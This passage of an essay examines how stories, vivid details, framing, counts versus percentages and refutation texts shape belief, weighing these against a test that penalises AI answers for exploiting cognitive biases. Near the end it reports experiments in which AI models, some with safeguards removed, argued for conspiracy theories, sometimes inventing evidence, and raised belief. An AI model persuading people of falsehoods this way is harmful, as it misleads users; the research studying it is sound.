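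Green and Brock propose several explanations. Absorbed readers may be less willing or able to dispute what they read. They may also treat the events more like their own experience, or adopt the views of characters they like. The first explanation draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's suggestion that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. Green and Appel's (2024) review of later work still includes reduced resistance to persuasion among the possible effects of absorption.

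The finding about false notes fits this explanation, but causation could run the other way, since noticing something implausible may make a reader less absorbed. The experiment with 258 people is better evidence, because Green and Brock used reading instructions to change how absorbed people became. When absorption fell, so did agreement with the story. But instructions that distract people from a story may also distract them from what it implies.

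If absorption does weaken criticism, that is a good reason to be careful with stories, even true ones. Katie's story could leave readers thinking that psychiatric patients often kill strangers, and the more absorbed they were, the less likely they would be to question that idea. But people can also be too quick to argue with something true. A patient who objects to everything her doctor tells her might listen to a story about someone in her position.

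Green and Brock note that stories often imply beliefs without stating them, which gives readers little to argue with. An honest writer can make up for this by stating the general claim after the story and giving the evidence for it. The reader can then question the claim, even if she wasn't inclined to while absorbed in the story.

### Stories and memory

Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) found that people understood stories more easily than essays and recalled them better. Their paper, *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants in all. In one comparison, with 120 participants, people scored 34% on memory for a story and 18% for an essay. In a smaller one, with 20 participants, the scores were 51% and 41%.

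The earlier studies had conflicting results, and some found that people remembered essays better than stories. Mar and colleagues report that their overall result did not depend on any single study. They also recorded whether researchers had matched the texts for content and difficulty, since a story about friendship might be easier than an essay about chemistry just because of its subject.

Mar and colleagues review several reasons researchers have suggested for the advantage. Stories usually present events in order and connect them by cause and effect, as people experience them in life. They use familiar words, and they let readers fill gaps with what they know about other people. If a character's friends hold a party without inviting her, the author doesn't need to explain that she will be hurt. Stories also stir emotions, and people tend to remember emotional events well. Familiarity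 and emotion are therefore probably part of why stories help people learn, but under a bias-exploitation test both would be grounds for suspicion.

It is less certain that a story is the best way to teach a particular fact. In an earlier study, *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko had 90 undergraduates learn about the circulatory system. They wrote that research had not settled whether students learn better from narrative or expository text. A student can also remember a story without remembering its point. Many people know that Newton saw an apple fall but could not explain what he concluded about the moon.

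Science communicators often face this problem, because a story is about particular people and events, while a scientific finding usually describes a general pattern. A writer who begins with one patient has to explain what that case has in common with others. Otherwise readers may remember the patient and draw their own, possibly wrong, conclusion.

### When a vivid detail gets in the way

Teachers also have reason to distrust vivid material. Educational psychologists call interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson "seductive details", and experiments have mostly found that they reduce learning. They may distract students from the main point or lead them to misjudge what it is.

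In 1796, the English doctor Edward Jenner tested vaccination by infecting a boy with matter from the cowpox sores on a milkmaid's hand. The boy did not fall ill when Jenner later exposed him to smallpox. The milkmaid had caught cowpox from a cow named Blossom. Students enjoy the cow's name, but it does not help explain immunity. The sores help a great deal, because they let students see how a mild disease could protect someone from a dangerous one. A test that looked for vivid details would flag both the sores and the cow's name.

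Relevance is therefore a better basis than vividness for choosing which details belong in a lesson, but relevant details can still deceive. Katie's murder is relevant to whether psychiatric patients are ever dangerous, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous they usually are.

A single case can show that something happens, and often how it happens, but not how common it is. Jenner's experiment on one boy made it plausible that cowpox protects people from smallpox, but he needed more cases to show that it does so reliably. A report of a plane crash may explain well how a mechanical fault brought down the plane and still leave readers with an exaggerated fear of flying. The report would be very useful to an engineer studying the fault but a poor guide for a nervous passenger deciding whether to fly.

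An overseer judging an AI's answer has to work out whether the AI is using an example to explain how something happens or to suggest how common it is.

### Frightening pictures on cigarette packets

Graphic warnings about smoking are a harder case. They are relevant, but a smoker who already knows that smoking causes lung cancer learns no further fact about her risk from a photograph of a diseased lung. If rational persuasion means supplying facts and reasons, the photograph seems to work by some other means. It is also an appeal to fear, one of the eight cues that Google DeepMind's evaluators look for.

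A pictorial warning about lung cancer is not necessarily manipulative just because smokers already know the risk. People can know a fact without thinking about it when it matters, and a smoker is unlikely to think about cancer each time she reaches for a cigarette. The picture reminds her, much as a checklist reminds a pilot of steps he already knows, and nobody considers a checklist an insult to the pilot's reason. The picture may also help the smoker appreciate what "lung cancer" means, which is a kind of understanding even if she learns no new fact.

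Critics can reply that the picture frightens her without informing her. It doesn't show how likely the disease is or how much quitting would reduce her risk. She may look away in disgust, or quit without thinking about it any more than before. A health authority might also choose a rare disease because it looks worse than a common one. And if a smoker already overestimates her risk, more fear will make her estimate even less accurate.

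Trials of pictorial warnings can measure whether the warnings lead more people to try to stop smoking, but that alone would not settle the dispute, since both sides can accept that fear changes behaviour. More useful evidence would show whether people who had seen the pictures judged the risks more accurately, and whether they were still glad of the warning after the shock had passed.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about nudges, which are subtle influences meant to lead people to better choices without forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. But one of the tactics it lists for Irving is to induce an emotion that makes a choice seem more appropriate "than it really is". By that standard, a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet is manipulative only if the fear it causes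 is out of proportion to the danger, and smoking is dangerous enough to justify a good deal of fear. The same photograph on a packet of harmless sweets would frighten people in the same way, but it would plainly be manipulative.

### A typical case and an unusual one

Suppose that 90 in 100 patients recover well from a knee operation and the other 10 have serious complications. A woman who is considering the operation asks what it is like. She might hear this:

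> Daniel had the operation in March. He hated the first week, but by June he could climb the stairs to his daughter's flat without stopping.

Or she might hear this:

> Daniel had the operation in March. He caught an infection in the first week, and in June he still could not climb the stairs to his daughter's flat.

Both stories include a named man, a daughter and a flight of stairs, and both could be true of real patients, but only the first describes what usually happens.

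Now suppose that the woman judges the risk by the stories she can remember, and that she remembers them all equally well. She has heard about ten operations, three of which went badly, so she puts the risk of complications at 30%. The story of Daniel's recovery lowers her estimate to 3 in 11, or 27%, slightly closer to the true figure of 10%. The story of his infection instead raises it to 4 in 11, or 36%. She relies on the availability heuristic in both cases, but only the infection story makes her estimate less accurate.

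A story's effect on judgement also depends on the listener. Another patient has heard about ten operations that all went well, and believes there is no risk. The story of the recovery leaves her estimate at zero, while the story of the infection raises it to 1 in 11, or 9%, which is almost exactly right. A surgeon who chose to tell her about the unusual case would therefore be correcting her mistake.

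In practice, people probably remember a bad infection better than an ordinary recovery. If the story of the infection affected the second patient as much as three ordinary stories, she would put the risk at 3 in 13, or 23%, and would now be too frightened. The surgeon can guard against this by telling her that about one patient in ten has a serious complication, and that Daniel was one of those who did.

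## Can facts be presented without a frame?

A surgeon explaining the risk of an operation can say that 10 patients in 100 have serious complications, or that 90 in 100 recover well. Framing is the choice between descriptions of the same facts that lead people to different judgements. It is a special problem for a test that counts exploiting cognitive biases as manipulation, because a writer can avoid anecdotes and repetition but cannot report a risk without choosing a description.

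### Lives saved and lives lost

The most famous framing experiment asks people to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 152 students a choice between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option.

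Another 155 students read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain option, even though saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

Neither programme is the wrong choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, and as Gaines (2025) notes in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, disliking risk is a taste, not an error. The error is to switch programmes when only the description changes. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging one mountain taller than its neighbour, then reversing the judgement after walking a little way along the valley.

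Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people think of outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. A simplified version, which ignores the theory's adjustments to probabilities and takes the value people place on a number of lives to be its square root, shows how this produces the reversal. When people think about lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2, so they prefer the certain option. When they think about deaths, the certain option is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth ⅔ × −√600, or about −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

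This effect has replicated better than the one in the story about Rokia. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The effect was 0.60 on a scale like that of *g*, about half the original 1.13, and was statistically significant in 86% of the samples.

Gaines tested whether the wording would still affect people's choices during a real epidemic. In the autumn of 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to choose between two ways of relaxing their state's pandemic restrictions. Choices differed by only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, too small a gap to rule out chance. But he also collected 11 other estimates from experiments run that year, and most were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues. His own wording may have made the options easier to compare,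 since it mentioned "200 of those 600 people". The effect is real, but researchers do not yet know why its size varies.

### Survival and mortality

Doctors and patients face a similar choice of words. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and had to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others saw how many would be dead.

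| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of people chose radiation when they saw the survival figures and 44% when they saw the death figures. Physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to nothing seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

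*Describing treatment effects to patients*, a 2003 review of 40 experiments on framing in health decisions, supports the finding. People were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than mortality. However, framing effects were less convincing in the better studies and in those that looked at actual decisions.

Favourable wording also had opposite effects in the two experiments. Describing outcomes in terms of lives saved led people to avoid a gamble with 600 lives, while describing them in terms of survival led people to accept the immediate risk of surgery. Knowing that a message uses a favourable frame is therefore not enough to predict whether it will make the reader more or less cautious.

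It is hard to say which description of the cancer treatments is misleading, because both give accurate figures and the right choice depends on the patient. Surgery offers a better chance of living five years, but a patient who mainly hopes to see her daughter married next spring has a reason to choose radiation. We can check whether she understood the figures and whether her choice fits her wishes, but we cannot judge the two frames by how many people choose surgery.

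### Percentages and people

In other cases one description clearly helps people reach the right answer. Consider a screening test for a disease that affects 1% of people. The test detects 90% of those who are ill, but it also gives a positive result for 9% of those who are healthy. A woman who tests positive wants to know how likely she is to be ill. With percentages, she needs Bayes' theorem:

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

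A patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but few patients could work this out in a waiting room. The same facts are easier to use as counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Negative | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

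She can now see that she is one of 98 people with a positive result and that only 9 of them are ill. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because they already reflect how rare the disease is. The percentages refer to different groups, the ill and the healthy, so the reader has to account for the sizes of those groups herself. She would still have to do this if "9%" were replaced with "9 in 100 healthy people".

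Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments (1995) are the classic evidence that people solve such problems correctly more often with natural frequencies than with percentages. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) also found a benefit, though many people still get the answer wrong, so a doctor who uses counts should still check that her patient has understood them.

Choosing between counts and percentages means choosing a frame, since both describe the same facts but lead people to different judgements. Counts work partly because they are easier to take in, but they bring a patient's estimate closer to the truth. A rule against influencing people through framing would still discourage doctors from using them.

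Counts don't guarantee a good explanation, though. "The test finds nine of every ten people who have the disease" is also a count, and it encourages the same mistake as the misleading message about Ruth. A writer who uses counts also still has to choose between good news and bad. In one of the trials reported in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, some medical students read that a treatment was effective for 4 people in 10, while others read that it was ineffective for 6 in 10. A doctor explaining the screening test must similarly choose whether to say that 9 of the 98 people are ill or that 89 are healthy.

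### Half the risk, or one case in a thousand

Suppose a drug reduces the number of people who have a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its maker can truthfully say that it halves the risk, and a sceptic can truthfully say that it prevents one stroke per 1,000 people. The maker is giving the relative reduction in risk and the sceptic the absolute reduction. If *p* is the risk without the drug and *q* the risk with it, then

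absolute reduction = *p* − *q*, and relative reduction = (*p* − *q*) / *p*.

A third measure, the number needed to treat, is how many people must take the drug to prevent one case. It equals 1 / (*p* − *q*). The table shows how much information "halves the risk" can leave out.

| Cases per 1,000 without the drug | Cases per 1,000 with it | Relative reduction | Cases prevented per 1,000 | Number needed to treat |
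|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |

These differences affect what doctors and patients say they would do. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that halved their ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. In another group, 18% said the same of a drug that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions could fit the drug in the second row of the table. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study in which patients with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when told the relative reduction. Refusals rose to 23% with the absolute reduction, 32% with the number needed to treat and 56% with the patient's own probability of benefit.

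The doctors in the two groups had different information, so these results are not necessarily further evidence of irrationality. Those who read "from 98% to 99%" knew the starting risk, but those who read "by 50%" had to guess it to work out the absolute reduction. A doctor who guessed that the risk was one in five would have had an excellent reason to take the drug. Survival and mortality figures are different, because anyone who knows that 90 patients in 100 survive can work out that 10 die.

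*Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making for prostate specific antigen (PSA) screening* describes patients who had to choose between two equally effective drugs. When one drug's benefit was stated in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms, 57% chose the first and 15% the second. If the patients had enough information to see that the drugs were equally effective, the larger-sounding relative figure influenced them for no good reason.

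A relative figure still has honest uses. A patient whose risk is far above average may be able to apply it to herself, while the average number of cases prevented would understate her benefit. But an advertiser can exploit the difference by giving benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. Suppose the drug prevents one stroke per 1,000 people and causes one serious bleed per 1,000. "It halves your risk of stroke, and only one person in 1,000 has a serious bleed" makes the benefit sound much larger than the harm. An overseer could notice this mismatch without knowing anything about the drug and ask for both figures in the same form. She would be looking for an unequal comparison, which is a much more specific fault than the use of a frame.

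### What a choice of words reveals

Some researchers doubt that people who respond to a frame are making a mistake. David Mandel suggested that readers of the disease problem take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second. When he added the word "exactly", 59% chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 43% when it was described in terms of deaths, a smaller gap than the 58% and 26% he found with the original wording.

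Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, so the reduction could have been due to chance. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" included. They add that a colleague, Uri Simonsohn, uses "exactly" whenever he runs the experiment in class. In two recent years, 63% of his students chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose to let 400 die. Mandel's explanation does not seem to account for the effect.

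On a subtler explanation, the two descriptions state the same fact, but a listener can also learn something the words do not state from which one the speaker chooses. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) studied how people describe a glass filled to the middle. Speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to think that someone has been drinking from it. Sher and McKenzie (2006) called this information leakage.

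The same may be true in a hospital. Suppose half of all operations are ones that the surgeon would recommend. When surgeons recommend an operation, they quote the survival rate 80% of the time, and when they don't, they quote it 40% of the time. Otherwise they quote the death rate. By Bayes' theorem,

P(recommends | quotes survival) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%,

P(recommends | quotes deaths) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

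A patient who trusts her surgeon's judgement has a good reason to be keener on the operation when the surgeon tells her the survival rate rather than the death rate. She is responding to a hint of advice in the surgeon's choice of wording, although she might not describe it that way.

This account probably explains some framing effects and not others. Experimenters assign the descriptions at random, so the wording reveals nothing about their opinions, but participants may not realise this and may respond as they would to an ordinary speaker. The account less easily explains what happened when Tversky tried the disease problem on public-health officials. Kahneman recalled, in a passage Gaines quotes, that the officials showed the same effect and responded with "embarrassed silence" when confronted with the inconsistency. If they had thought they were following a sensible hint, they might have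 defended their answers.

Where a speaker's choice of frame does leak information about their opinion, the account changes what we should object to. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate because she recommends the operation is indirectly giving her honest opinion. A surgeon who thinks the operation is unwise but quotes the survival rate because he needs the fee is giving a false impression of his opinion. Both patients respond to the same frame in the same reasonable way, so we have to look at the surgeon to explain what goes wrong.

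If a doctor always quotes the survival rate rather than the mortality rate, his choice between them gives patients no information. Patients who know this can ignore his choice of words, but he will mislead those who assume he talks like other doctors. Chatbot users may be in a worse position, since most have little idea how the chatbot chooses between descriptions.

### Does unavoidable influence excuse deliberate steering?

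Some defenders of nudges argue that framing cannot be manipulative because nobody can avoid it. A doctor has to give the results of an operation as survival or death rates, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Since they will influence people whatever they do, it seems unreasonable to accuse them of manipulation for choosing the option they think will do the most good.

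The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that even though we are bound to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, this does not by itself justify doing so on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job standing near the door and deliberately bumps him out just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones could not avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse bumping his rival off the train. The entry cites Douglass (2022) and Renzo (2025) for similar arguments.

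Even if facts must be presented in some frame, it does not follow that the speaker had to use this one, or that choosing it for this purpose was innocent. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate to get a patient's consent could have quoted the mortality rate, just as Jones could have left his rival alone.

But Jones could also have stood as still as the crowd allowed and left any bumping to chance. The surgeon has no such option, because once she knows about framing effects she cannot go back to choosing her words innocently. She could toss a coin to decide which figure to quote, which would stop her from steering patients towards the treatment she prefers, but whichever figure the coin picked would still influence them. With the screening test, tossing a coin between percentages and counts would be worse than choosing deliberately, because half the patients would get the explanation that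 is harder to understand.

A better comparison for the honest surgeon is a passenger who knows that the train is about to brake and that he will fall against someone, so he turns towards a man holding a rail. He deliberately chooses whom to fall against, but he does so to avoid harm. The subway argument shows that deliberate framing can be wrong, not that it always is. The doctor is right, for example, to choose counts so that her patient can understand her result.

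Because frames are unavoidable, a bias-exploitation test is hard to apply in practice, even if that excuses nobody. If a developer penalised every frame known to influence people, an AI model could not answer a question about surgery without being penalised. It might learn to avoid giving figures altogether.

### Would it help to give both frames?

One remedy is to give both descriptions. The 2003 review recommends expressing information in more than one way, and a surgeon can do this in one sentence: "Of 100 people who have the operation, 90 live through it and 10 die." The patient doesn't have to work out either figure from the other, and the surgeon has not hidden the less welcome one.

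The evidence suggests that the choices of people who see both descriptions often don't fall between those of people who see only one or the other. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival and death rates together were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only death rates, much like people who saw only survival rates. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a similar result for a more effective but more toxic treatment, which people found less desirable with negative wording than with positive or mixed wording.

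These results could mean that seeing only the death rate distorts people's choices and that adding the survival rate corrects the distortion. They could also mean that the survival rate outweighs the death rate when people see both. We can't tell which is right from the choices alone, so it would help to know what people understood and whether they were still content with their choice later.

Gaines's pandemic experiment included a version that described the outcomes as both deaths and lives saved. People chose the certain option more often when they read both descriptions than when they read either alone. The order of the information may have contributed, since the description of the certain option gave the deaths before the lives saved, while that of the gamble began with the chance of saving everyone. Two messages that both give every figure can therefore still differ in what they put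 first.

Researchers can test whether order matters by showing people the same two frames in different sequences. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When good is stickier than bad*, examine differences between gains and losses in this kind of experiment. If the first description shapes how a patient understands the second, giving both does not make the message neutral. A hospital could balance this influence across patients by varying the order, but each patient would still be influenced.

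Giving both frames also makes a message longer. A full comparison of the two cancer treatments needs 12 figures, and a frightened patient may remember only the last one. The surgeon may do better to give a few figures both ways and then ask the patient what they mean to her. If she chooses surgery after hearing survival rates but changes her mind after hearing death rates, rewording the figures again will not show which choice is really hers. The surgeon can instead ask how much the next year matters to her compared with the four after that.

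## Do hard truths need these techniques to be understood?

A ban on stories, analogies and deliberate framing would do little harm if people understood a plain statement of the facts just as well. Even among plain statements, the choice can affect understanding. Patients interpret a test result correctly more often from counts, known as natural frequencies, than from percentages. With harder truths, people can hear a simple statement, repeat it accurately, and still not believe it or know how to use it.

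### Why a correct statement can fail

Under Newton's first law, an object keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line unless an unbalanced force acts on it. A book sliding across a table soon stops if nobody pushes it, so many students conclude that movement always needs an unbalanced push. When a lecturer tells them that the forces on a book moving at constant speed are balanced, they may take him to mean that the push is only slightly stronger than friction, which is what they already thought. They can then write his sentence in an exam without having changed their minds.

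A student with no opinion about forces only has to learn something new, but a student with a misconception has to reorganise what they know. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues that learners need more than correct information to reorganise their knowledge, and that they also have to examine their own ideas and work out where they went wrong. In Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024), the educational researcher Robert Danielson says that people absorb correct and incorrect ideas alike, so a misconception can interfere with learning the truth later. Medical students in the study *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* found it harder to correct a misconception than to fill a gap in their knowledge.

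### Stating the mistake and rejecting it

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong, and gives the correct account, usually with an explanation. An ordinary expository text gives only the correct account. For the sliding book, a refutation might add that many people think the push must be stronger than friction, but that a stronger push would make the book speed up. A reader who has both ideas in mind can see that they conflict, so she is less likely to mistake one for the other.

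*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutations increased accurate beliefs more than other texts on the same subject did (*g* = 0.37), an effect about as large as that of repetition on belief. They reduced inaccurate beliefs by about as much. Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that restating a myth rarely makes it more convincing, and that the effect is small when it does.

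The results varied widely. For accurate beliefs, the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.53 to 1.26. Danielson and colleagues tested 26 possible explanations for the variation, and none accounted for it. For example, the advantage was no larger when the refutation was more story-like or used more concrete words than the text it was compared with.

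An experiment on Newton's laws compared a refutation with both a plain lecture and a conversation. Muller, Bewes and colleagues, in *Saying the wrong thing*, randomly assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to one of four videos, all containing the same correct physics:

- a concise lecture
- the lecture with extra interesting material
- the lecture with common misconceptions stated and refuted
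- a conversation in which a student voices those misconceptions and a tutor helps him to correct them

The refutation improved learning by 0.79 standard deviations compared with the concise lecture, and the conversation by 0.83. These are large effects, but Muller and colleagues analysed only 364 of the 678 students who took part, excluding the rest for reasons such as dropping out, skipping part of the video or rushing the tests. Students who knew little physics benefited most, and presenting the misconceptions did not hold back those who knew more.

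The conversation included a character for students to follow, but it helped them hardly more than a single speaker who refuted the same mistakes. In this case, most of the benefit seems to have come from discussing the misconceptions.

*Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* notes that a minority of studies find no difference between refutation and exposition. The medical students, for instance, improved about as much with standard texts as with refutation texts, perhaps because both gave the answer and explained it.

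On balance, the evidence suggests that stating a hard truth is often not enough for readers to understand it. A refutation helps by adding an argument that readers can assess for themselves. A bias-exploitation test would be unlikely to flag that, so the success of refutation texts does not show that hard truths need the techniques the test would penalise.

### The table that pushes back

Analogies are a better test of the objection, because they rely on familiarity and intuition. Brown and Clement (1987) interviewed 21 high-school students who had not studied physics, and 14 said that a table does not push up on a book resting on it. It is natural to think that the table is just in the way, and a student who thinks so can take "the table exerts an upward force" to mean that the table stops the book from falling, which she never doubted.

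A teacher can start with something the student already believes. If she presses down on a spring, she feels it push back. She may accept this and still say that a table is nothing like a spring, so the teacher next asks her to imagine a book on a thin, flexible board. The board bends under the book and pushes back like the spring, but it also looks like a table. Finally, the student sees that a solid table bends too, but too little for anyone to notice. Physics teachers call the board a bridging analogy, because it connects a case the student understands with one she does not.

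The comparison is also sound physics. Suppose that each support pushes back with a force *kx*, where *k* is its stiffness and *x* is how far it has sunk. A book of weight *W* comes to rest when *kx* = *W*, so

*x* = *W* / *k*.

A book weighing 10 newtons (about a kilogram) would sink 10 centimetres into a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, bend a board ten times as stiff by 1 centimetre, and bend a table with a stiffness of 10 million newtons per metre by a thousandth of a millimetre. All three push up on the book with a force of 10 newtons. The student's intuition about the spring is therefore correct, and the analogy helps her apply it to the table, which she can't see bend.

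Brown and Clement divided the 14 doubters into two matched groups. One worked through an explanation with bridging analogies, and the other through a more standard explanation based on examples. The first group did better on the table problem and on new problems, and found their explanation more understandable and believable. With only 14 students, the experiment at best suggests that some examples teach better than others. It doesn't show that examples teach better than plain statement, because both explanations used examples. Brown and Clement warn that an example that convinces a teacher may not help a student at all.

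*Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students preconceptions* (Clement, 1993) reports on longer lessons about stationary objects, friction and forces between moving objects. Students who took them improved much more than a comparison group. But the lessons also included class discussions about whether each analogy was valid, so the improvement can't all be credited to the analogies. *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning* (Brown and Clement, 1989) describes four tutoring sessions in which analogies noticeably changed two students' ideas but not the other two's. It suggests that a student may need to discuss the analogy with a teacher and form a new picture of how the table works.

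A chain of analogies can also lead to a false conclusion. A spacecraft that runs out of fuel keeps moving, because there is almost no friction in space. But familiar examples can suggest that it would stop. A cart stops soon after its driver stops pushing it, and a sledge on snow slides further but also stops, both because of friction. A judge has to know some physics to see that the chain about the spring holds and the one about the spacecraft does not.

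### Can facts change a conspiracy believer's mind?

Conspiracy theories present a different difficulty. Almost anyone can understand the claim that astronauts landed on the moon, but some people refuse to believe it. Many psychologists have thought that facts would not change their minds, because believing in a conspiracy meets a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the facts did not address each person's reasons for believing.

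In one study, 2,190 believers discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that tailored its evidence to what each person had said. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so it did not turn most believers into sceptics. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, and added that the needs that had led people to the theories remained.

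*Just the facts* then tested which part of the conversation reduced belief, in an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the AI's task. The AI still reduced belief when it told people that it wanted to change their minds, when it was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Of the AI's strategies, only those based on reasoning helped explain why people changed their minds.

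This is strong evidence against the idea that people need rhetoric to accept an unwelcome truth. But facts seem to persuade much better when they are tailored to the person. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some believers discussed their theory with an AI, others read a list of 15 facts with sources, and the rest debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the debate about pets, discussing the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point in each.

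Unlike the list, the conversation answered each person's own arguments, went on for several rounds and could include sympathy, questions and metaphors. After the attempt on Trump's life, when little was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. The researchers did not vary these strategies at random, so their results cannot show which ones mattered. Still, taken with *Just the facts*, the results fit Pennycook's comment to MIT Sloan that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". A refutation text does much the same for a whole class by addressing the mistake most students are likely to make.

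### The same method can spread a falsehood

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned an AI that argued for or against it. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated about nine in ten false.

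The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. The researchers removed the safeguards from the first version, left the second as it was, and allowed both to lie. They told the third to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the AI's main factual claims that the fact-check rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
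|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the AI could lie, conversations full of apparent facts raised people's belief in a theory about as much, on average, as they lowered it. The truth did produce more of the largest changes. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The similar averages fit the finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) that AI's advantage over expert human persuaders came from supplying more information.

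The instruction to be truthful cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds, but the AI remained about as good at arguing against the theories. One reason for the smaller increase is that the AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Without them, the average increase was still only roughly 8 points, so the instruction also weakened the AI's arguments when it did promote the theory.

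Honesty about each fact did not prevent the AI from misleading people. When the AI was instructed to be truthful, arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by about 5 points, even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. An AI could suggest that governments spray people from aircraft by truthfully mentioning that governments have seeded clouds to produce rain and leaving the user to connect this with the trails behind planes.

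The fourth study tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories or refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists this use, but the usual safeguards did not guarantee that resistance.

### When would a penalty on rhetoric cost little?

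These experiments give the criterion some support. An AI that can correct a false belief by giving people facts that address their reasons for holding it probably doesn't need moving stories or displays of sympathy. The physics students also learned nearly as much from a direct refutation as from a conversation between two characters. On subjects like these, penalizing rhetoric might make an AI's explanations duller but not much less effective.

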